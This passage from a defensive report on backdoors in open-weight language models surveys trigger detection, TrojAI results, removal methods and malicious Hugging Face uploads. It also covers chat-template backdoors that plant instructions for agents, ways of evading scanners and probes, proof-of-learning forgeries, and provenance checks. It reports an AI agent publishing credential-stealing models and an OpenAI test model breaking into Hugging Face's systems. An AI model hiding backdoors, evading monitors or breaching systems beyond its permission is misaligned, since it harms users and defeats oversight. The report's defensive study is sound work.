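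One of the test models quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter came first, about six standard deviations above the average. In a model trained to become romantic with distressed users, prompts about a parent's death and a relative's serious illness scored about as high. An auditor could guess the trigger from groups like these without activating the backdoor.

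The method can give a useful hint even when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Two of the suspect models came from a 2024 trojan-detection competition, whose organisers had poisoned the human feedback used in training so that a secret suffix made the model obey harmful requests. The ranking did not reveal the suffix, but requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals.

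Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, each with about 7 billion weights. The user needs a clean model for comparison and gets a ranking of prompt groups, which doesn't establish that a model has a backdoor, because some group ranks first even in a clean model. In an ordinary version of Qwen2.5, topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked first, probably because of the developer's training. The researchers also added a few groups because they were close to known triggers, and a random collection of prompts might not contain any that close.

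They then tested an attacker who knew the method and trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. This made the backdoor less reliable, and the researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide it without weakening it. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group had fallen to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

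### Reading activations without the trigger

Someone monitoring a model in use can also train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that almost perfectly distinguished cases where a backdoored model was about to misbehave from cases where it was not, even though their training examples did not include the trigger. Such a probe could raise an alarm when the trigger arrives, but it does not find the trigger beforehand. An attacker could also train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

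*LLM Forensics* (2026) used models that switch from English to French or German when they see a trigger. The researchers split the activations into separate features, and some features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but changing those features did not always change the behaviour. The researchers also knew the trigger, which a user would not.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the defender knows the bad behaviour and wants to find out which situation triggers it. Their methods recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to describe its own trigger.

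### TrojAI's tests on hidden models

The largest trials in which defenders did not know which models had backdoors come from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme. The evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, also called trojans. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on models the teams had never seen.

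In the image rounds, the evaluators added patterns or colour filters to training pictures and changed the labels. They usually trained the smaller models from scratch and created the backdoors in large language models by fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models are easier to check because a defender who has the original can compare the weights and examine only what changed.

The programme's main measure was the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. These are the best results for methods that reconstruct triggers:

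| Round | Hidden test models | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

BAIT was one of the detectors with a perfect score on language models. If six of the 12 models had backdoors, a random ranking would separate them perfectly only once in 924 tries, so the score is unlikely to be luck. But a handful of clean models is too few to tell whether a detector has a false alarm rate of 1%. The backdoors were also strong, with attack success rates above 95%. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier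 round on question answering, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

In each round, the teams received labelled examples of clean and backdoored models, which a user would not have. There were 1,000 examples in June 2020 and 12 in the language-model round. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors fitted their own round too closely and were sensitive to details such as how long the evaluators had trained a model. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, despite the perfect score in April 2024.

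False alarms were a problem throughout the trials. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. Flagging one can be useful because an attacker could exploit it, but its presence does not show that anyone tampered with the model.

### Competitions and audits

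Another competition tested whether people could recognise reconstructed triggers. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier and disclosed 12 of them to the competitors. They showed the reconstructions to 100 people, who chose from eight answers. In the second-best entry, from a TrojAI team, 92% recognised a clownfish and 88% a sandwich, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture and 3% an apple. Recognition for that entry averaged about 45% over the 12 disclosed backdoors, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A detector can therefore correctly report a backdoor without showing its user what the trigger is.

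In a blind audit, investigators look for hidden behaviour in a language model without being told what it is. Haselhorst and colleagues cite a 2025 study of such audits by Marks and others, and consider these audits feasible but labour-intensive. They intend their own ranking to help auditors decide where to look first.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user could also skip detection, assume every downloaded model has a backdoor, and try to remove it. Ordinary fine-tuning is sometimes enough, but many backdoors survive it. Pruning deletes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor more than the main task. Selective amnesia trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labeled examples.

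TrojAI tested removal on image classifiers. All figures are percentages after treatment:

| Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24 | 71 | 51 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20 | 84 | 91 |
| Correcting the activations | 7 | 96 | 98 |

A user who pruned a clean model would have lost much of its accuracy with no benefit. The other two methods did better, but their developers had trained them on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of which had known backdoors, so the methods might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of backdoor.

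Language models were harder to repair. The best overall entry lowered the average attack success rate to 66%, from a starting level of about 80% (inferred from the published scores). Another entry lowered it to 41%, but the treated models then answered only 25% of questions correctly on a standard multiple-choice test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

Researchers are still looking for gentler removal methods. The 2026 work on critical neuron isolation found that a trigger makes a harmful request look harmless in the model's internal activations, which gives pruning a more specific target. Targeted latent adversarial training has improved removal in some models, even when the trigger is unknown. But, as with fine-tuning, a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the removal worked.

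### What a scan tells a user when backdoors are rare

Suppose a hub has a million models and 100 of them contain backdoors. A scanner catches 87% of the backdoors, as Microsoft's did across its 47 test models, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,086 | 989,914 | 1,000,000 |

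Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged models has a backdoor. TrojAI's rounds did not have this problem because about half of their models had backdoors. With an even split, about 99% of the models the same scanner flagged would have a backdoor.

Microsoft's scanner makes false alarms easier to handle because it returns a candidate trigger that someone can test. But at ten minutes per model, checking 10,086 flagged models would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A hub that blocked every flagged model would reject almost 10,000 clean uploads to stop 87 backdoored ones.

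A clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 76,000, but most of the reassurance comes from the assumption that backdoors are rare. If a user instead had reason to think that one in ten models from a source had a backdoor, they could expect about 91% of the flagged models to have one, so a warning would be worth taking seriously. But about one in 70 of the models that passed would also have a backdoor, which may be too many for a hospital or a bank.

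These figures also assume that real backdoors resemble the ones in the tests. If 50 of the 100 backdoors on the hub were of a kind the scanner could not detect, a clean scan would lower the risk only to about 1 in 17,500. Attackers can also download published scanners and check that their model passes before they upload it.

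## Observation of public model hubs: what has been found in circulation

In the detection trials, researchers planted most of the backdoors themselves. Security companies and independent researchers also search public model hubs, mostly Hugging Face, to find out what strangers upload. They have found many malicious repositories (a repository is the folder that holds a model and its files). In the attacks they have reported since 2024, the harm came from files around the weights or from a program attached to them, not from anything the model had learned.

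### Three ways a download can do harm

A downloaded model can include code that runs on the user's computer as the model loads. This ordinary malware can steal passwords or give an attacker control of the machine. Most language models also come with a chat template, a short program that turns each conversation into the format the model expects, and an attacker can add hidden instructions to it. The weights themselves can also contain a backdoor.

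News reports also use "backdoor" for malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, so a headline about backdoors on Hugging Face may not be about how a model behaves.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes four scans that Hugging Face runs on every upload. One looks for known malware and another for saved files that could run dangerous commands. A third uses a tool from the company Protect AI to analyse model formats, and the fourth uses one from JFrog to look for vulnerabilities in program files. None of these scans checks the weights for a backdoor.

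| Source of harm | When it acts | What the hub's scans can see | What the safetensors format prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | When the user loads the model or starts a supplied script | Known malware and many dangerous commands, but not every malicious script | Code in the weights file, but not in other files |
| Chat template | With every prompt, or only when a trigger appears | Nothing, in a 2026 upload test | Nothing |
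| Weight backdoor | When the trigger appears | Nothing | Nothing, because backdoored weights are ordinary numbers |

### Code that runs when a model loads

Many developers save models with pickle, a Python tool whose files can contain commands as well as numbers. Opening such a file runs the commands. In early 2024 JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden and unwanted when a user loaded them, and the hub had detected none of them. Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, but JFrog considered ten "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica article that l33tdawg (2024) reposted.

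A year later, the security company ReversingLabs found two models that let a stranger control the user's computer. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains how they got past Picklescan, the hub's tool for checking pickle files. The attacker had deliberately damaged each file at a point after the malicious commands. Picklescan reported an error at the damage but did not flag the commands, which a computer opening the file would run before it reached the damage. The models seem to have been on the hub for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new method. Hugging Face removed them and improved Picklescan.

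The safetensors format keeps such commands out of the weights file by storing only the model's grids of weights, called tensors, and a description of them. According to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the software that opens the file also rejects it unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot add a program at the end. An attacker could still hide a program in the least significant digits of the weights, as the 2021 study EvilModel did, but it would do nothing until other code extracted and ran it.

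The safetensors format protects only the weights file, and a repository usually has several others. Some models come with their own Python code, which users must allow through the trust_remote_code setting. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's software for loading models, that let an attacker's code run even with this setting off. The attacker only had to change the model's configuration file, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 through 5.2.x. Users of those versions could have been vulnerable even if they chose safetensors and refused all outside code.

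### Fake copies of well-known models

Several of the malicious repositories that researchers found in 2026 contained no weights. The attacker used the name of a real model to get people to run a script.

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text, in late April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). On May 7 the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation under the account name Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the imitation's model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word but told users to run a supplied script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that started the download had a name suggesting that it checked a file's integrity.

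The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count is therefore almost useless for estimating how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

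In October, Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, as Antipov (2026) summarises in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known open-weight language model, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. If the user had allowed outside code, the malware ran before any model loaded. The hub's scanners did not flag the repositories because they checked for known malware and unsafe file formats but did not analyse what the Python code would do.

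The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, of which one accounted for 28,412. That repository contained no model, only a script that used the server to mine cryptocurrency. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, and warns that downloads are not the same as infected servers. The researchers did see nine computers, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

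*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes an earlier upload, from March, that used the same disguise. It contained no real weights and gave the attacker remote access. It had 108 downloads, and no scanner on the hub had flagged it when its discoverer reported it three days after the upload.

Attackers are also starting to automate this work. In November JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole login details, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The first upload ran on the agent's own machine and exposed its operator's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

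### Hidden instructions in a chat template

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. The chat template produces that text and marks which parts come from the user, the model and the developer's system prompt. The template can include conditions, such as "if the user's message contains this phrase".

Fogel and colleagues use such a condition to build a backdoor without changing any weights. Write T(m) for the text that the honest template produces from a conversation m, and p for the attacker's instruction. The altered template produces

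p + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T(m), otherwise

For example, the template could include an instruction for a shopping assistant to recommend a certain brand whenever someone mentions running shoes. The model tends to follow the instruction because it appears where the developer's instructions normally go, and the user never sees it. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

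The researchers tested this on 18 models. When the trigger was present, the share of factual questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 15% on average. A second backdoor made models include the attacker's web address more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the models did as well as before.

Results for agents varied more. On one standard test, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with one model and 19% with another. On a second test, a defence lowered the success rate from 83% to 36% for one model, but the agent could then complete none of its ordinary tasks.

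Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face to test whether its scans would detect them. The scans raised no warnings, and the researchers then removed the models. Their published evidence is a screenshot of one completed scan, but the result is unsurprising because none of the hub's four scans checks the instructions in a template. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Neither had committed to a fix by the time the paper came out.

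Templates are much easier to check than weights because a person can read them. A user can compare a downloaded template line by line with the one the original developer published. A difference does not prove an attack, because many organisations customise their templates.

A hub could also check the templates. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with files in GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights, settings and template in a single file. These repositories contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about seven working weeks. An automated filter could look for templates that search for a particular phrase and add instructions, although an attacker who expected this could disguise the code.

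### The scan of 3.27 million repositories

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the open-source security project Malspark. These repositories included 226,310 with GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

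One Hugging Face account published two GGUF models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the last tensor. Software that opens a GGUF file reads only the parts listed at the start, so it ignores the added data and the model works normally. At first, nothing in the file would have started the program. The attacker later changed the chat templates so that every answer began with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that copies downloaded before this change contain the program but not the command.

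The other account had published three models with an altered template aimed at AI agents. When the user's message contained a phrase such as "What is", the template inserted an instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This is also a backdoor, but it is in the template rather than the weights. The trigger is so common that many users would have set it off within a few questions.

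Reports differ on whether the five models are still available, mostly because they describe different days. All five were online when Düzgün published on November 27. Faisal reports that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day, and cites a later count of 2,807 downloads. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed on November 29 that all five were disabled on Hugging Face, but found an identical copy of one file, with 173 downloads, on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

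Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this figure does not measure how many models are harmful. The scan looked for suspicious templates and for extra bytes in model files but did not test how the weights behave, so a model with a weight backdoor would have passed. Malspark's tool is also not designed to find malicious Python scripts like those in the fake Qwen2 repositories. The scan also could not count anything already removed, such as the AI agent's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier.

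### How people choose a model, and how copies spread

Most users cannot inspect a model, so they rely on its name, its publisher's reputation and its popularity. Fogel and colleagues describe high download counts as an informal sign of safety. But Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and the imitation of Privacy Filter shows that an attacker can inflate both downloads and likes. Attackers can also inflate popularity on other sites, such as the code-sharing site GitHub. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that accounts in a late November 2026 campaign gave one another's GitHub pages about 340,000 stars. That campaign mostly used web pages, not models.

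A publisher's name can also mislead users. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, an altered version of the open-weight model GPT-J-6B. The researchers edited the weights so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but otherwise behaved almost exactly like the original. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark differed by 0.1 percentage points. They uploaded it under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J-6B.

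Even careful users often cannot get a model in the format they need from its original developer. Developers usually publish the full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into smaller files that run on a home computer. Users therefore have to trust the volunteer as well as the developer. About 90% of these smaller versions on Hugging Face use the GGUF format. The most downloaded of the five models in the Malspark scan had "Qwen3.5" and "GGUF" in its name, so it looked like an ordinary conversion.

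Someone who converts or fine-tunes a model may also pass on a problem without noticing it. About 180,000 repositories use 3,130 templates, or roughly 58 repositories per template, so people copy templates far more often than they write new ones. A poisoned template in a popular conversion could spread the same way, and so could a weight backdoor if it survives each developer's changes.

Removing the original does not remove these copies. After Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, deleted the first group of accounts behind the fake Qwen2 models, 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov reported on the case, a copy of the most downloaded one was still available from another account. The deletions also did not affect malicious files that users had already downloaded.

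Checking the publisher's name would not help if an intruder altered a model on the hub itself. In July 2026 an AI model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company's findings cover only the systems and logs it examined.

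### Has anyone confirmed a malicious weight backdoor?

None of these incident reports describes a weight backdoor that someone planted to harm users. Models with altered weights do circulate. One of them, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration that its makers announced. Microsoft's researchers also downloaded two of the 47 backdoored models in their scanner tests from Hugging Face, but they already knew that both had backdoors.

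Attackers may have easier ways to make money than weight backdoors. They could profit from the fake Qwen2 models as soon as someone loaded them, without training anything. A weight backdoor is useful only if people keep using the model, the trigger appears, and the planted behaviour benefits the attacker. This could change as more people give agents access to passwords and command lines, because attackers could then steal as much through a backdoored agent as through ordinary malware.

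The lack of confirmed weight backdoors is still weak evidence that none exist. Malware leaves traces, such as an unfamiliar program or a connection to a strange address, and many companies look for them. Pluto found the first group of fake Qwen2 models through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. A weight backdoor may leave only a wrong answer that looks like an ordinary mistake. Even the two malicious pickle files went unnoticed for more than eight months on a hub that scans for that kind of malware.

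A search for weight backdoors would also take far more work than the Malspark scan. Comparing a file's length with the list of tensors at its start is enough to find extra bytes, but current weight scanners have to run the model. At ten minutes per model, one computer would need about 62 years to check 3.27 million repositories.

Suppose someone ran a smaller search, checking 1,000 randomly chosen models with a scanner that catches 87% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did in its tests, and found none. They could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one model in 290 has a backdoor. On a hub the size of Hugging Face, that would allow for anywhere from zero to about 11,000 backdoored models.

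Even a working trigger would not prove that the publisher planted it, since the behaviour could also come from poisoned data or a shortcut the model learned by accident. Investigators can often infer the purpose of malware, for example from the address to which it sends stolen passwords. To do the same for a backdoor in a model's weights, they would usually need the training record, which most downloads lack.

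## Evidence about origin and training: signatures, attestations and proofs

Several methods can supply part of the missing training record. They range from the simplest, which confirm only that a file has not changed since its release, to the most demanding, which prove that particular data, code and random numbers produced particular weights.

### Signatures and who checks them

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one weight in a model file changes its hash. A publisher can post the hash next to the download, but an intruder who replaces the model can often replace the hash too. If the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, an intruder without that key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered model.

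*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. A tool lists all the files in a release with their hashes and signs the whole list. Users who check the signature learn who signed the files and whether anyone has changed them since.

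This protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, which lets an attacker change the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release, and checking it when the model runs, would have prevented the attack.

Publishers can also sign a model without guarding a long-term key. With the free service Sigstore, they log in with an existing account, receive a short-lived certificate, and sign the model. A public log records the signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google prototype on the model hub Kaggle that signs every upload this way under the uploader's identity. Such a signature does not cover anything that happened between training and upload.

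Users have to know whose signature to expect. Under IBM's instructions for its Granite models, users enter the address of the IBM account that should have signed the model. The account that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed its own malicious files, and anyone who expected that account's signature would have found it valid.

Some large publishers now sign models routinely. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. Users have been slower to check signatures. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), verifying a signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

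*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines how open-source projects use 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged. Of these, 3,757 (22%) were referenced in the code of at least one project. The study identified recurring patterns in how Python programs load these models, and none included a check of the model's origin. However, developers who load flagged models may be less careful than most, and some organisations may check signatures outside the code.

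### Checking a converted copy

Any fine-tuning or conversion changes the files, so someone has to sign them again, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. This affects the many people who run a smaller version of a model converted by a volunteer. The volunteer can sign the new file, but the signature does not connect it to the original weights or show that the volunteer did not add a backdoor.

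A user could instead repeat the conversion and compare the two files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to repeat the conversion. The GGUF format has no field for the software environment used to make the file, and only 19 model cards named the version of the conversion program.

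The environment matters because computers round their results. Some compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. The last digits can then differ, which can change the compressed weights.

Liu and Tsai used only the published information to try to reproduce 4-bit files from four repositories of Qwen models, and failed every time. When they added the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for compressing each part, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on x86 processors, the type in most PCs. One compiler setting also gave identical files on all the platforms they tested and increased the model's prediction error by only 0.06%. Volunteers could therefore make most new conversions checkable with little extra work.

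Accepting a near match would be risky. In the researchers' tests, small changes to up to 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among the rounding differences from an honest conversion, and their statistical test failed to detect a targeted change to the embeddings. Even an exact match shows only that the volunteer did not tamper with the model. If the original publisher planted a backdoor, an honest conversion reproduces it.

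### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary recommendations for what an AI system's bill of materials should contain. The recommended entries include the model's producer and hash, the model it derives from, the training methods, and the origin and hash of each dataset. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that Allan Friedman, who led work on bills of materials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA until July 2025, liked many of the categories but found many hard to measure or even define.

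Publishers do not currently provide enough information to fill such a list. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to compile bills of materials from the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The lists scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, and 39% named a dataset. Almost all had an entry under "description", but only 211 of these entries were meaningful. The tool found no statement of intended use for any model, which may partly reflect its own limits. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined all 1.9 million models then on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% declared their training datasets in the standard field.

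Even a complete list would be the publisher's own account, and a publisher who had trained on poisoned data could list only the clean part. In July 2026 CISA and its partners added a signature field to their general standard for bills of materials. The signature lets a recipient confirm who wrote the list, but the standard does not cover full verification of the list's accuracy, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026).

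### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about which program it ran on which inputs. Google's newer federated system uses this for its servers. A publisher could use it for training as follows:

1. The training program starts in a sealed area of the processor, and the chip computes the program's hash.
2. The program hashes the dataset and the starting weights, trains the model and hashes the result.
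3. The chip signs these hashes with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The user checks the signature, then compares the hashes with those of the published program and the downloaded weights.

Erfan and colleagues mention several systems that produce hardware-backed records of this kind, including Atlas, Laminator and AICert. AICert comes from Mithril Security, which also created PoisonGPT.

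The user no longer has to take the publisher's word for which program and dataset produced the model. But someone has to read the program, because the chip would sign the same kind of statement for a program that plants a backdoor. If the publisher started from someone else's weights, the attestation doesn't show how that person trained them.

The method fails if the publisher can get the key out of the chip. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It can extract the keys that recent Intel processors use to sign attestations, and someone with such a key could sign a false training record. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a publisher with its own data centre has. Renting the machine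 from a cloud company would make this harder, but the user would then have to trust the cloud company.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

A verifier can also check a training record by repeating some of the training, which needs no special chip. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this as a way for owners to show that they had trained a model and not stolen it:

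1. During training, the owner saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights, every k steps. The owner also records which examples each step used, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The verifier measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and selects the largest jumps.
3. For each selected jump, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the k steps with the recorded examples and settings.
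4. The verifier accepts the record if every result is within a distance δ of the saved checkpoint.

The tolerance δ is necessary because different processors may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Suppose a computer rounds to a whole number after every addition and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, each 0.4 is rounded away and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, they round to 1 and the total is 1,001. Training involves vast numbers of additions, and these differences build up.

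Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Someone who steals a model has its final weights but not the intermediate weights from training, so a forged sequence should contain at least one large jump that no real training can reproduce.

Later researchers found forgeries that took less computation. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues made up a series of checkpoints, then slightly altered the training examples so that repeating the training steps gave results close enough to each fake checkpoint to pass verification. Fang, Jia and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original proposal, described simpler attacks in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023).

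One of these attacks divides the path into steps smaller than the tolerance, δ. Suppose the stolen weights are at a distance of 100 from a random starting point and δ is 0.5. The thief places 250 checkpoints 0.4 apart on a straight line between them and records a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats a step, the weights hardly move and end up 0.4 from the next checkpoint, which is close enough to pass. Another attack includes a few large, genuine training steps, so that the verifier checks those and not the fake ones. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

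Hiding a backdoor may be easier than disguising a theft, because the publisher can do most of the training honestly. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints, and the publisher secretly used poisoned data in five of them. A verifier who repeats 20 segments at random misses all five about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the verifier would have to repeat about 450 segments. Even repeating a poisoned segment might not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned data might have changed the weights by less than the tolerance.

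### Checking the data, and repeating the run exactly

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a way to check a whole training run without repeating it. They relied on the fact that a model briefly overfits to data it has just been trained on. The verifier takes text that the publisher claims to have used between two checkpoints and measures the model's loss on it at each. If the loss falls more than it does on similar text from elsewhere in the corpus, the model probably trained on that text in that segment. Combined with their other checks, this test caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time.

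The test exposes a publisher who lists documents that were not used in training. It is much less useful against a publisher who leaves a few poisoned documents off the list, because the verifier has no copy of them to test. To notice their effect, the verifier would have to rerun the training segments that included them, precisely enough to detect a small difference.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds the intermediate results. Two processors that get 2.41 and 2.42 both round to 2, but if they get 2.499 and 2.501, one rounds down and the other up. The trainer logs which way it rounded in such borderline cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, the researchers exactly reproduced the training of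 an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million on three types of NVIDIA processor.

Requiring an exact match also makes disputes easy to settle. If an auditor repeats the run and gets different final weights, the two sides can compare the hashes of their checkpoints to find where they first disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons, and a third party then needs to repeat only the segment of training that ends at that checkpoint. But the auditor has to repeat the entire run first, which takes at least as much computation as ordinary training. The auditor also needs the publisher's data, which many companies will not share.

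### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A publisher could use a zero-knowledge proof to show how it trained a model without revealing the data to anyone. The publisher first releases two commitments, which work like hashes, one to the dataset and one to the weights. It then produces a mathematical proof that running the agreed training program on that dataset gives those weights. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the training.

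Proofs of training are slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each training step used 16 images and took 15 minutes to prove, while checking the proof took 0.13 seconds. A single pass over the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would require 3,125 steps, which would take about 33 days to prove at that speed.

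Training is easier to prove for adapters because they have so few weights to train. In *zkLoRA* (2025), Liao, Wang and colleagues reported proofs of adapter training for Llama models with up to 13 billion weights. These proofs do not cover how the base model was trained, so they do not rule out a backdoor in it. Proving the pre-training of a model that size would be a much bigger task.

### An honest publisher and 250 poisoned documents

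Suppose a publisher honestly trains a model of that size on text from the web, and unknowingly collects 250 poisoned documents that a stranger put online. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, that many were enough to plant a backdoor. The publisher then applies every method described so far.

| Method | Result | Whom the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | The publisher, and the service that confirmed its identity |
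| Repeated conversion | Exact match | The original publisher |
| Bill of materials | Accurate, with the correct hash of the poisoned corpus | The publisher, and everyone whose text is in the corpus |
| Hardware attestation | Valid | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, whoever read the program, and the authors of the corpus |
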